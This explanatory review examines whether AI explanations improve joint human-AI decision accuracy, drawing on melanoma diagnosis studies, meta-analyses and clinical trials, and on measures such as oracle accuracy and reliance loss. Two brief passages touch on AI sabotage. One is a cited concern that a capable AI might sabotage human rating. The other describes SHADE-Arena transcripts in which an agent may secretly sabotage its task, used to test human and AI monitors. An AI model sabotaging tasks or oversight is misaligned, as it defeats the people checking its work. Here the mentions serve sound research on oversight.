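# Can AI explanations raise joint human-AI accuracy when the human makes the final decision?

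## What is being compared, and why the person keeps the final say

In AI-assisted decision-making, an AI system gives advice and a person makes the final decision. *Explain to Decide* (Rogha, 2023) describes judges who weigh a computed estimate of whether a defendant will reoffend, and child-welfare staff who use risk scores to decide which reports of abuse to investigate. The system gives an answer, such as a diagnosis or a score, and often an explanation, which here means anything it shows to support or account for that answer. Researchers call the work of producing such explanations explainable AI. They hope that people who can see the reasons for an answer will notice more often when it is wrong. Testing whether people decide more accurately this way takes several comparisons.

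For example, a dermatologist looks at a magnified photograph of a dark spot and decides whether it is melanoma, the skin cancer that causes most deaths, or a nevus, an ordinary mole. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) built an AI for this task and tested it with 116 clinicians in three phases. In the first phase, the clinicians worked alone. In the second, they saw the AI's diagnosis. In the third, they also saw a written list of the warning signs the AI had detected (such as grey patterns or black dots near the edge), outlines marking those signs on the photograph, and a confidence level. The AI diagnoses melanoma whenever it detects at least two signs from a list that dermatologists approved, so the signs it shows are the ones that produced the diagnosis.

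### The four conditions

The melanoma study gives balanced accuracy for each of the four conditions that a proper test needs. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of melanomas and the share of moles that the clinician or the AI diagnosed correctly.

| Condition | Score | What remains unknown without it |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 66.2% | Whether the help improved decisions at all |
| AI alone | 81% | Whether copying the AI every time would have done better |
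| Person with the AI's answer | 72.3% | Whether a gain came from the explanation or from the answer |
| Person with answer and explanation | 73.2% | What the explanation does |

Chanda and colleagues found a gain of about seven points between the first phase and the third. About six of those points came in the middle phase, which added only the AI's diagnosis, and the remaining difference is small enough to be chance (p = 0.34). Without the middle phase, they could have credited the whole gain to the explanations. The third phase added the AI's confidence level along with its reasons, so the study cannot separate their effects.

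The 81 percent for the AI alone should also be read with care, because it comes from the AI's own test set of 200 lesions, while each clinician judged only about fifteen images. A fair comparison scores the person and the AI on the same cases, because which one is more accurate can change from one set of cases to another. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked crowdworkers to judge whether AI-written sentences were factually accurate, and had a second AI judge them too. Over all 1,918 sentences, the second AI was right 87.7 percent of the time and an individual person 75.1 percent. On the 280 sentences where that AI was least confident, it scored 60.5 percent and the people 71.3 percent.

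In a follow-up to the melanoma study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025) gave 76 dermatologists 16 images each, first with the AI's diagnosis and later with both the diagnosis and an explanation. Balanced accuracy rose from 79.9 to 82.7 percent, a statistically significant gain. But the study did not measure the dermatologists' accuracy without AI, so the result does not show whether they did better with the AI than they would have alone.

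The order of the phases is a second problem. Every dermatologist saw the explanations on a second viewing of the same images, which may account for part of the gain. The study cites radiology research to argue that doctors remember medical images poorly. That addresses the concern about memory, but the dermatologists may also have improved with practice. In Jain and colleagues' experiments, unaided raters from the same pool improved from 75.1 to 82.7 percent between the first wave and the third. A safer design puts different people in each condition and runs the conditions at the same time, as Jain and colleagues did with ten separate groups in their second wave.

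Experimenters also choose whether to tell participants after each case if they were right. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reviewed 74 published studies and found that most had overlooked design features like this, which help people learn. People who never see the outcomes have little chance to learn when to believe the AI's reasons, so a poor result from such an experiment may not carry over to a workplace where people do see them.

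### Two standards and two kinds of error

Joint accuracy is the share of final decisions that are correct when a person decides with AI help. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) compare it with two standards in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a review that pools results from 106 experiments. Augmentation means that joint accuracy is higher than the accuracy of the person alone. Complementarity, which they call synergy, means that joint accuracy is higher than that of either the person or the AI alone.

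In an invented set of 100 cases, each with two possible diagnoses, a doctor alone gets 70 right and an AI alone gets 80. If the doctor gets 76 with the AI's help, there is augmentation, because she beats her own score, but no complementarity, because she doesn't beat the AI's. At 84 there would be both. If the doctor alone had instead gotten 80 and the AI 70, a joint score of 76 would mean that the AI's help made her less accurate.

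Augmentation is the easier standard to meet, sometimes too easy. Steyvers and Kumar (2023) point out in *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* that many studies meet it mainly because the AI was more accurate than the participants, who could improve by following its advice every time. The doctor in the first example would go from 70 to 80 that way without exercising any judgement.

The AI was right in 80 cases and wrong in 20. Suppose she rejected 10 of its right answers (underreliance) and accepted 14 of its wrong ones (overreliance). She then corrected 6 of the AI's mistakes but changed 10 of its right answers to wrong ones, which gives her score of 76, 4 below the AI's. To reach complementarity, she has to correct more answers than she makes wrong, and also beat her own unaided score. An explanation could help her reduce either error. It could also make her accept more of the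 AI's answers, both right and wrong, in which case the two effects may cancel and leave joint accuracy about the same.

Counting overreliance this way includes mistakes that have nothing to do with the AI. Jain and colleagues found that unaided raters were right only 61.5 percent of the time on the low-confidence sentences that the AI misjudged. They therefore count overreliance only when people do worse with the AI than without it on sentences the AI misjudged. This measure is stricter and more informative, but it requires the person-alone condition.

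### Why the AI does not simply decide

If a doctor working with an AI is right about 76 of 100 patients, and the AI alone would be right about 80, the doctor makes four more mistakes than the AI would. Steyvers and Kumar ask why anyone should involve a person in such a case if no ethical or legal consideration requires it. There are several answers, and only some assume that the person improves accuracy.

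Someone has to answer for mistakes, which is a reason for a person to keep the final say even if the AI would make fewer of them. Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues (2026) argue in *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making* that an AI system cannot bear responsibility for harm, so people should set the goals and sign off on decisions with serious consequences. According to Rogha, a false alarm in child-welfare screening can leave a family with lasting trauma and stigma, while a wrongly dismissed report can leave a child with an abuser.

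Some laws also require human oversight. In the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the EU AI Act requires providers to supply high-risk systems in a form that lets the people overseeing them disregard, override or reverse an output and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output automatically. Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa already enforce less specific requirements for human involvement, according to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025). But being able to override outputs helps people little if they cannot tell which ones to override.

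Other reasons do concern accuracy. The person may know things the AI does not. A dermatologist in a clinic has information about the patient, whereas participants in the eye-tracking study by Chanda and colleagues had only the photograph. Experiments that give both parties the same picture remove this advantage, so they probably understate what a person can add in practice, though it is hard to say by how much.

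Developers also use human judgements to supervise AI systems, both in training and in testing, and an AI can do some of that judging more accurately than a typical rater. Jain and colleagues still expect people to stay involved, because an AI that is better overall may fail unexpectedly on particular problems, human preferences change and only people can supply them, and a sufficiently capable AI might sabotage the rating process. The risk of sabotage is a concern about future systems more than a finding. But when a check is meant to show whether an AI can be relied on, another AI's approval is weak evidence until somebody has checked that AI too.

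The reason the person keeps the final say also determines which comparison matters. Vaccaro and colleagues accept augmentation as a useful measure where legal, ethical or safety reasons rule out full automation. A hospital that cannot let the AI decide alone mainly needs to know whether explanations improve on showing the AI's answer without them. An organisation that is free to automate should look for complementarity, because without it the organisation could use the person or the AI alone, whichever is more accurate. Where the person is there to supervise the AI, average accuracy may matter less than how many of the AI's wrong answers the person catches.

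### What the different explanations show

Feature highlights mark the parts of the input that most influenced the AI's answer. In a text, these are words. For a child-welfare risk score, they might be a short list of factors with the number of earlier referrals at the top. The reader learns which factors affected the score but has to judge separately whether they should have.

Heat maps do the same for images by colouring the regions that most influenced the output. In skin-cancer tools they are common: *Human-centered AI as a framework guiding the development of image-based diagnostic tools* found image-based explanations in 17 of 26 papers, most often from a heat-map technique named Grad-CAM. A heat map shows where the AI's attention lay and leaves the reader to guess why. If the lower left of a mole lights up and the dermatologist finds a suspicious feature there, she will naturally assume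 that the AI responded to that feature. It may have responded to a ruler or a surgical pen mark in the same region. The melanoma study's combination of named signs and outlined regions was an attempt to close this gap. (Its consulting dermatologists had a more practical complaint about heat maps, which was that the colours hid the lesion.)

Similar examples are past cases with known outcomes that the AI treats as close to the present one. A doctor can compare them directly with her patient, a familiar way of reasoning, but she does not learn which similarities the AI relied on.

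Language models, the systems behind chatbots, can give reasons in ordinary prose. Jain and colleagues built an assistant that splits a sentence into its factual claims and gives arguments for or against each one, citing what it found on the web. Such explanations are easy to follow and to argue with, but they don't necessarily describe how the model reached its answer. Gonzalez and colleagues warn that explanations written after the answer can be incomplete or misleading.

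Quoted evidence comes without an argument. In one version of the same assistant, raters saw search results and word-for-word passages from web pages, with links, but no verdict. The quotations are certain to be genuine, but the pages they come from may be unreliable or irrelevant, and the AI chose which passages to show.

Feature highlights and heat maps mostly give information about the AI, which is what a developer looking for faults needs, while quoted evidence gives information about the case. The person with the final say has to work out whether the AI's answer is right, and knowing how the AI reached it helps only to the extent that it bears on that.

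### Trust, satisfaction and the sense of understanding

Many studies ask participants how much they trust the system, how satisfied they are with it, or how well they understand it. These ratings are easy to collect and tend to be higher when the system gives explanations. In the 2024 melanoma study, adding explanations to the AI's diagnoses raised clinicians' trust in those diagnoses by about 17.5 percent and their confidence in their own by about 12 percent, but hardly changed their accuracy.

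There is little sign that trust rose where it was warranted. On a ten-point scale, clinicians' trust averaged 6.95 for diagnoses in which the AI had high confidence and 6.96 for those in which it had low confidence, even though they could see the confidence level in this phase. Trust varied much more with agreement, averaging 7.55 across both AI phases when the AI's diagnosis matched the clinician's own and 4.8 when it did not. Clinicians agreed with 63 percent of the AI's wrong diagnoses before explanations were added and 67.9 percent afterward. That rise could be chance, but it is no sign that explanations helped clinicians catch errors.

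Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, explain why such gaps arise. Trust is an attitude, and reliance is what a person does with a particular piece of advice. Someone can trust a system highly because it tends to share their opinion, or distrust it but have to use it anyway. Raees and Papangelis are also wary of counting how often people agree with the AI, since a participant who accepts everything from an accurate system will appear to have good judgment without evaluating any of the advice.

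Perceived understanding is also an imperfect measure. Gonzalez and colleagues note that people frequently overestimate how deeply they understand things. A participant can therefore sincerely say that an explanation made the AI clear and still be unable to spot its next mistake. Satisfaction is even less closely tied to accuracy, because a quick and pleasant consultation can end in the wrong diagnosis. Chanda and colleagues add, in the eye-tracking study, that participants may skew their self-reports towards what they think the researchers expect.

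Trust affects whether doctors adopt a system at all, and the 2024 study presents its result in those terms. Whether adopting the system improves diagnoses depends on which of its answers they accept. Accepting more of the AI's answers in general tends to help people who are less accurate than the AI and harm those who are more accurate, and a trust questionnaire doesn't measure which group someone is in.

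## How teams compare with people alone and models alone

The melanoma study covered one task, one AI and 116 clinicians. A different task or a weaker AI could have produced a different result, so answering the general question requires combining many experiments. A meta-analysis does this by converting their results to a common scale and averaging them, giving more weight to the more precise ones.

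### What Hedges' g measures

Different experiments measure performance by the share of correct answers, the size of the errors, or a quality rating. Hedges' g makes these results comparable by expressing the difference between two average scores in standard deviations, which measure how widely individual scores spread around their average.

Suppose 20 people working alone average 70 points on a test and 20 people working with an AI average 75, with a standard deviation of 10 in both groups. The difference is 0.5 standard deviations. Small samples tend to exaggerate this figure, so Hedges' g multiplies it by about 1 − 3/(4N − 9), where N is the total number of participants. Here the multiplier is 0.98, so g is 0.49. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average person with the AI does better than about 69 percent of the people working alone. Researchers conventionally call a g of 0.2 small,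 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

A g depends on how spread out the scores are, so it can't be read as percentage points. If the scores in the example had been twice as spread out, the same five-point gain would have given a g half as large. A pooled g therefore shows which side did better and roughly how large the difference was relative to the spread, but not how many more patients received the right diagnosis.

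One experiment can also yield several values of g. If it compares three explanation formats with a single control group, all three values depend on how that group happened to perform. Vaccaro and colleagues use a model that separates chance error in each value from differences between values within an experiment and from differences between experiments. This prevents an experiment with several conditions from being treated as several independent experiments.

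### The picture up to 2023

For their 2024 review, Vaccaro and colleagues looked for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that reported scores for the person alone, the AI alone, and the two together. Of 5,126 papers, 74 qualified, and these contained 106 experiments and 370 effect sizes (g). In more than 95 percent of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input.

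On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64, 95 percent confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74), which is augmentation. But on average they did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (g = −0.23, 95 percent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07), so there was no complementarity.

Results varied widely around that average. For complementarity, about 98 percent of the variation between results was beyond what chance error would produce. Much of it depended on whether the person or the AI performed better alone. Teams outperformed both when the person was better (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

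Part of this contrast follows from the definitions, because any augmentation counts as complementarity when the person is stronger than the AI. People who worked with a stronger AI improved a lot on their own scores (g = 0.74) but remained well below the AI. The definitions don't explain that shortfall, because people could have matched the AI by copying all its answers.

Vaccaro and colleagues give the example of experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, which used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an equally accurate AI for different tasks. Participants saw the AI's answer and, in some cases, a description of how accurate it was on that type of item. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 percent of the time, the AI alone 73 percent, and people with the AI 69 percent. In classifying bird images, people alone were right 81 percent of the time, the AI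 alone 73 percent, and people with the AI 90 percent. The AI's help raised people's accuracy by 14 percentage points on the reviews and 9 on the birds, but only the bird task showed complementarity, where people with the AI are more accurate than either alone.

The suggested explanation is that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. Thomas Malone, who co-wrote the review, gives the same explanation in MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*. It is plausible, but comparing these two tasks can't establish it, because they differ in more than the participants' skill. For example, people and the AI may have made more of the same mistakes on the review task than on the bird task.

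The results also depended on the type of task. About 85 percent of the effect sizes came from decision tasks, in which participants chose from a fixed set of options. On these tasks, teams did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone, with an effect size of −0.27. On creation tasks, such as writing a text or making an image, the effect size was 0.19, but this is too uncertain to count as a gain (the interval runs from −0.09 to 0.48). The difference between the two types of task is statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that it comes from how the work is shared. In most decision experiments, the person and the AI each do the whole task and the person then chooses, whereas creative work has routine parts that an AI can take over. Only three of the experiments assigned separate subtasks in advance, which is too few to test this explanation.

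Explanations made no significant difference to augmentation or complementarity, and neither did showing the AI's confidence. Vaccaro and colleagues concluded that researchers may wish to put less effort into these features. That conclusion seems too strong, because their analysis treats word highlights and written reasons as the same thing and compares different experiments rather than randomly assigned groups within one experiment. If explanations help in some settings and mislead in others, the average effect could be close to zero. The review also had too few studies to check whether explanations work differently with different types of AI. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, a re-analysis of the same studies, found that explanations were associated with complementarity only where participants also received feedback on outcomes.

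### The 2026 update on generative AI

Most of the systems in the 2024 review made classifications or predictions and could not hold a conversation or write out an argument. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the review for generative AI, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the numbers. They also relaxed the entry requirement, accepting experiments that reported the scores of people alone and of people with AI even if they did not report the score of the AI alone.

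| | 2024 review | October 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems | Mostly not generative | Generative |
| Papers | 74 | 420 |
| Against people alone | g = 0.64 (370 effect sizes) | g = 0.53 (1,955 effect sizes) |
| Against the better of the two | g = −0.23 (370 effect sizes) | g = −0.35 (171 effect sizes) |

The two collections share almost no studies, so finding a loss in both is stronger evidence than finding it in one. They do not show that complementarity has become rarer with generative AI, because the confidence intervals for the two losses overlap widely and the newer loss shrinks to −0.20 when eight outlying experiments are left out. That smaller loss is still significantly below zero.

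The main weakness of this comparison is that only 54 of the 451 experiments measured the AI alone, so the gain of 0.53 and the loss of 0.35 come from largely different sets of studies. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that these 54 may differ systematically from the rest. For instance, researchers may be more likely to test the AI alone on tasks with clear right answers that the AI can work out without a person.

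Results for explanations were more favorable in the update than in 2024. Experiments in which the AI gave an explanation showed greater augmentation (p = 0.002). Vaccaro and colleagues report no such link with complementarity, but so few experiments measured the AI alone that a link could exist and go undetected. They do report that dividing the work into separate subtasks was linked to both augmentation (p = 0.005) and complementarity (p = 0.031).

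If explanations are linked only to augmentation, meaning that the team is more accurate than the person alone, that is weak evidence that they help people catch errors. People can also become more accurate by accepting more answers from an AI that outperforms them. In the experiments that measured both people alone and the AI alone, augmentation was larger when the AI was more accurate than the people.

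The link may not be due to the explanations. Vaccaro and colleagues tested each feature separately, without correcting for the number of tests, and call the results exploratory. Crowdworkers benefited less from AI than other participants did (p < 0.001), so if experiments with explanations recruited fewer crowdworkers, explanations would appear more useful than they were. The pooled scores also mix accuracy with speed and creative quality, so explanations could affect g without affecting joint accuracy.

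Using AI agents for the review adds another source of error. Agents built on OpenAI's GPT models screened 15,495 records, selected 2,403 papers for a full reading and kept 420. The three researchers checked 30 papers at each stage, and so did a separate agent built on Anthropic's Claude. The Claude agent agreed with 90 percent of the screening decisions and 83 percent of the decisions after full reading, where the disagreements were over papers it could not open. It found no wrong mean, standard deviation or sample size in the 30 papers whose extracted data it checked.

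Finding no errors in 30 papers is reassuring about how accurately the numbers were copied, but it is compatible with errors in as many as one paper in ten. It is weaker evidence that the agents correctly recorded which experiments included an explanation, and the result on explanations depends on those records. Vaccaro and colleagues call for larger independent audits that would cover such coding.

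In both meta-analyses, smaller experiments reported larger gains over people alone, a pattern that often arises when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished. The tests found no significant pattern of this kind for complementarity. The team's gain over people alone is therefore more likely to be overstated than its loss against the better of the person or the model alone.

### Why medical reviews sound more positive

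Reviews of AI in medicine are more favorable. Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, surveyed 140 studies published between 2015 and 2025 and classed the findings of 121 (86 percent) as positive. Of the 87 studies that compared people with and without AI, 76 were positive. Another medical review, *Prioritizing human-AI collaboration in healthcare*, claims that people and AI together can outperform either alone, but supports this with a table of representative studies rather than a pooled estimate.

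Most of the apparent conflict comes from the choice of comparison. According to *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?*, an essay on the language people use about AI, people with AI outperformed people alone in 85 percent of the studies in the 2024 meta-analysis. That is almost the same share as in the medical survey. The 2024 result turns negative only when teams are also compared with the AI alone, a comparison that medical researchers often omit. Strong and colleagues counted 67 diagnostic studies that compared clinicians with and without AI. Of these, 36 also reported how the AI did alone, so the other 31 cannot show complementarity, however large the gain.

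Some researchers choose on principle not to compare teams with the AI alone. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* argues that the relevant question is whether physicians supported by AI outperform physicians working alone, because AI systems play a supporting role in clinics and regulators require human oversight. That comparison is useful to a hospital that has to keep a doctor in charge, but it can't show whether the doctor and AI together outperform the AI alone.

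Trials that report all three scores show how much the verdict depends on this. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, clinicians worked on difficult kidney cases and scored a success if the right diagnosis was among their top three. Fixed suggestions from a language model raised their accuracy from 37.2 to 57.5 percent. GPT-5 alone scored 77.1 percent. The trial is a 20-point success by one comparison and a 20-point failure by the other. (The unaided clinicians had no other reference material to consult either, which may have made the gain larger than it would be in practice.)

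In another trial, *From Tool to Teammate*, 70 clinicians diagnosed cases either with traditional resources or with an AI that combined its own assessment with theirs and commented on where they differed. They averaged 75 percent with traditional resources, 85 percent when the AI gave its opinion first and 82 percent when it gave its opinion second. The AI alone scored 90 percent. The scores of clinicians working with the AI did not differ significantly from the AI's own score, so the trial does not show that the teams were either less or more accurate than the AI alone.

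| Task | Person without AI | AI alone | Person with AI | Change from person without AI | Difference from the better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | +14 | −4 |
| Bird images | 81% | 73% | 90% | +9 | +9 |
| Kidney cases | 37.2% | 77.1% | 57.5% | +20.3 | −19.6 |
| Diagnostic cases, AI's opinion first | 75% | 90% | 85% | +10 | −5 |
| Diagnostic cases, AI's opinion second | 75% | 90% | 82% | +7 | −8 |

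People using language models may not even do better than people working alone. In an earlier trial by Goh and colleagues, described in the nephrology paper, doctors with access to a model scored only 2 points higher than doctors with conventional resources (confidence interval −4 to 8). The model alone scored 16 points higher than both groups.

Pooling such trials doesn't yet settle much. In *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found ten eligible peer-reviewed studies but could combine only two on diagnostic accuracy. They estimated that clinicians with a language model were 1.59 times as likely to be right as those without one, but the confidence interval ran from 0.08 to 32.74, which allows for both a large harm and a large benefit. Combined scores for diagnosis and treatment rose by 4.88 points on average, but a new study's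 result would probably fall anywhere between a 32-point loss and a 41-point gain. In the studies that also tested the AI alone, clinicians with AI did not consistently beat it.

The choice of comparison is only part of the explanation. Strong and colleagues also counted faster work and greater user acceptance as positive findings, and counting positive studies gives a tiny gain the same weight as a large one. They caution against treating their 86 percent as an estimate of effectiveness. They also cite an analysis of 52 clinical studies, which found that AI could improve clinicians' performance but that full complementarity was uncommon. By this stricter standard, results in medicine are much the same as in other fields.

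The medical evidence on explanations is also mixed. Strong and colleagues found 53 studies in which explanations or displays of uncertainty were prominent. Of these, 38 reported that these features made the AI easier to interpret and diagnoses more accurate. In 22 studies, including some of those 38, certain formats added mental effort or led clinicians to rely too much on the AI.

In Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information* on the 2024 meta-analysis, a referee raised a different objection to the whole approach. The referee argued that hospitals and courts keep people involved mainly out of concern about rare, serious errors, which barely affect average performance. Vaccaro and colleagues accept in the published version that a person who prevents a few very serious mistakes may be worth having even if the average score falls. This is a fair criticism of the measure, but it doesn't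 show that people do catch such mistakes. An experiment could test this by weighting errors by severity and including enough of the rare cases to measure how often people notice them.

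## The best achievable joint accuracy and how teams fall short of it

The teams in those experiments could have improved more if the person and the AI made different mistakes. A doctor can gain accuracy by choosing well between her own diagnosis and the AI's, but she gains little if both misdiagnose the same patients.

### Counting who is right

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared people and an AI on 952 questions, including reading comprehension, logic puzzles, graduate-level science, fact-finding, and transcripts in which the reader had to say whether an AI assistant was behaving suspiciously. The AI's answer was the one that GPT-5-mini, a small language model from OpenAI, gave most often in 20 attempts. The human answer was the most common one among up to three lay raters.

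| | People right | People wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 390 | 266 | 656 |
| AI wrong | 85 | 211 | 296 |
| Total | 475 | 477 | 952 |

The AI was right on 656 of the 952 questions (68.9 percent), and the people were right on 475 (49.9 percent). On 85 questions (8.9 percent), the people were right unaided and the AI was wrong. This share is called the opportunity. Adding it to the AI's accuracy gives the oracle accuracy of 77.8 percent, the score from choosing the correct answer whenever either side has it. On the remaining 211 questions, neither side was right, so choosing between their answers could not help.

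The "unaided" raters could search the web and even consult other AI tools, as long as they did not rely on AI alone. The count also describes a small panel, and individual raters were right only 43.5 percent of the time.

Xu and colleagues first tried to gain the 85 questions that the people got right and the AI got wrong by routing, which uses a rule to send each question to either the people or the AI. They asked the AI how confident it was and corrected those figures using its record on other questions. Their most accurate rules used the people's answer only when the AI's confidence was low and, in one version, the people's confidence was high. These rules reached a joint accuracy of 69.3 percent, with four more right answers than the AI alone. They sent only 9 of the 85 questions to the people, and the net gain of four suggests that they also replaced about five right AI answers with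 wrong ones. Xu and colleagues estimate that the study had about a 5 percent chance of detecting a gain this small, so the gain may be luck.

The AI's confidence was a poor guide to where people could help. It averaged 0.65 on the 85 questions that only the people got right and 0.52 on those that both got wrong, so low confidence was more a sign that a question was hard for everyone than that people could correct the AI. Deferring to people whenever the AI's confidence fell below a cut-off would have reached only 69.5 percent accuracy, even if the correct answers had been used to choose the best cut-off.

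Xu and colleagues also tested helping people with the 122 questions where the AI's confidence was lowest. A new group of raters saw the AI's two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. With each rater's answers counted separately, they were right 38.3 percent of the time, compared with 28.4 percent for unaided raters and 37.7 percent for the AI alone. They beat the AI by two answers out of 366. When the researchers instead used the raters' most common answer to each question, the help raised accuracy only from 35.2 to 38.5 percent.

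### Why the oracle sets the bar too high

Routing and assistance achieved only a small share of the possible gain in these results. Part of the shortfall arises because the oracle's accuracy includes lucky guesses, which makes both methods look less successful than they are.

Suppose an AI answers yes/no questions with 70 percent accuracy, and its human partner answers by flipping a coin. Out of 100 questions, the AI gets 30 wrong and the coin gets about 15 of those right, so oracle accuracy is about 85 percent. But the coin contains no information about the questions, so nobody could know when to follow it instead of the AI. The best policy is to follow the AI every time, which gives 70 percent accuracy.

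The largest opportunity in the study, 21.9 percentage points, was close to what random guessing would produce. It came from SHADE-Arena, a set of transcripts in which an AI agent may be secretly sabotaging its task. The raters answered yes or no and were right 42.2 percent of the time, which is worse than chance. The AI was right 57.8 percent of the time. Pairing the AI with coin flips would give an average oracle accuracy of 78.9 percent, and pairing it with the raters gave 79.7 percent.

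Across the three sets of transcripts about deception, the AI made 49 errors, and the raters were right on 28 of them. Random guessing would have been right on 24 or 25. The raters may still have known some of the answers, since they scored 73 and 83 percent on the other two sets, but the oracle can't separate knowledge from luck, and luck accounts for many correct answers on yes/no questions. A guesser would be right on only a quarter of the AI's errors with four options, and on almost none with free-text answers, so the opportunity elsewhere in the study is more credible.

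To use an opportunity, the chooser needs some sign of who is right. In one of the deception sets, Xu and colleagues noticed that people caught attempts at social manipulation that the AI missed, while the AI caught technical threats such as suspicious links. A chooser could act on that difference if it holds up, but it rests on very few transcripts. The test set had just seven that only the people got right.

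### An ideal decision-maker without hindsight

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proposes a more realistic ceiling. It is the accuracy of a hypothetical decision-maker who sees the case, the person's own answer and the AI's answer, but not the outcome. She knows how often the person and the AI are each right in similar cases, and she follows whichever is more likely to be right.

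Let h be 1 when the person is right and 0 otherwise, let a be the same for the AI, and let v stand for everything the decision-maker can see. E means the average over cases, and E[h | v] is the chance that the person is right given what is visible. For accuracy, the ceilings then differ only in when the choice takes place:

| Measure | Formula | How it chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Rational baseline | max(E[h], E[a]) | Once, for all cases |
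| Rational benchmark | E[max(E[h \| v], E[a \| v])] | Case by case, from what is visible |
| Oracle accuracy | E[max(h, a)] | Case by case, knowing the outcome |

The baseline is the accuracy of the human or the AI working alone, whichever is higher, and it is the standard for complementarity. The benchmark is the best accuracy achievable by someone who must pick one of their two answers. With the coin-flipper, both are 70 percent, and only the oracle reaches 85 percent.

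In an invented example of how a team falls short, a dermatologist and an AI each diagnose 100 photographs as melanoma or mole. They agree on 52 and are right about 48 of those. Of the 48 they disagree on, 32 are ordinary photographs, and the AI is right about 24 of these. The other 16 show a surgical pen mark near the lesion, which misleads the AI, and it is right about only 4. The dermatologist is right about the rest, 8 ordinary photographs and 12 marked ones.

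| Decision-maker | Right out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Dermatologist alone | 68 |
| AI alone (rational baseline) | 76 |
| Follows the AI except where there is a pen mark (rational benchmark) | 84 |
| Oracle | 96 |

Suppose that the real dermatologist doesn't notice the significance of the pen marks. She follows the AI in three-quarters of all disagreements, marked or not, and gets 74 right on average, 10 below the benchmark. She follows the AI in 36 disagreements, while the ideal decision-maker would follow it in 32. If she still followed it 36 times but chose the best 36 cases, she would get 82 right. So she loses 2 right answers by following the AI too often and another 8 by following it in the wrong cases.

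Guo and colleagues call these two amounts reliance loss and discrimination loss, and express each as a share of the gap between baseline and benchmark. The two losses have different remedies. Telling the dermatologist to be more sceptical of the AI could recover at most 2 answers. To recover the other 8, she would have to learn to recognise misleading photographs.

They applied the method to an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law-school admission questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. The teams were more accurate than either the people or the AI alone, but explanations did not significantly improve their accuracy, and Bansal and colleagues suspected that people relied on the AI too much. The reanalysis found that participants followed the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would, but that this reduced their accuracy very little.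 Most of their shortfall from the ideal came from following the AI on the wrong questions. If that is right, explanations that only raised or lowered people's general trust in the AI would have helped little in that experiment.

The size of that discrimination loss is uncertain. Estimating the benchmark requires many similar cases, but nearly every question in these experiments is unique. An "ideal" decision-maker fitted to unique questions in effect learns whether the human or the AI was right on each one, so the benchmark becomes the oracle and counts answers that were right only by luck. Guo and colleagues therefore present their estimate of the loss as an upper bound. They also compute a lower bound by grouping similar cases, and report that their conclusions still hold.

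Sometimes the benchmark shows that an experiment had little chance of finding complementarity. In Lai and Tan's study of fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much more accurate than the participants that even the ideal decision-maker hardly improved on it. A failure to find complementarity there is weak evidence about whether the explanations were any good.

A heat map or a list of highlighted words is computed from the case and the AI's answer. Guo and colleagues point out that such an explanation would not change the ideal decision-maker's choice, because she has already made full use of both. It can only help real people notice what she would have noticed. But an explanation that brings in outside evidence, such as a passage from a web page, can raise the best achievable joint accuracy.

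### Answers that neither side began with

All three measures assume that the final answer is either the human's or the AI's. *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) distinguishes this selection from an exchange of information, which can lead to an answer that neither proposed.

For example, a doctor is choosing among three diagnoses. She rules out the first from the patient's history and guesses the second. The AI rules out the second from the blood results and guesses the first. Both are wrong, so the oracle scores zero. If they exchange their reasons, only the third diagnosis is left. So the best achievable accuracy, using all the information both sides hold, can be higher than the oracle accuracy, just as it was lower with the coin-flipper. Reasons matter more here than in selection, because the two answers alone would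 not have led the doctor to the third diagnosis.

Experiments offer only hints of this. Eleven of the low-confidence questions in the study by Xu and colleagues came from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions. The AI got none of them right, and neither did the majority vote of unaided raters. Raters who saw the AI's top two answers got 2 right. The AI's second answer may have been correct on those two questions, and two questions are too few to be strong evidence.

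*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) provides larger numbers from seven clinical studies. In each, doctors made a diagnosis, saw the AI's advice and then made a final decision. In a study of colorectal lesions, the doctor's first diagnosis and the AI's advice were both wrong in 1,371 decisions, and the doctor ended up right in 245 of them. But in 173 other decisions, both were right and the doctor switched to a wrong answer. As in the melanoma studies, some of the improvement may have come from the second look at the case.

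### Where joint accuracy comes from

Whatever the ceiling, a team's actual score has a simple composition. Every right final decision falls into one of two groups: either the AI was right and the person adopted its answer, or the AI was wrong and the person replaced its answer with the correct one. If p is the AI's accuracy, the first group makes up p × agreement rate of all cases and the second (1 − p) × recovery rate. Therefore:

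joint accuracy = p × agreement rate + (1 − p) × recovery rate

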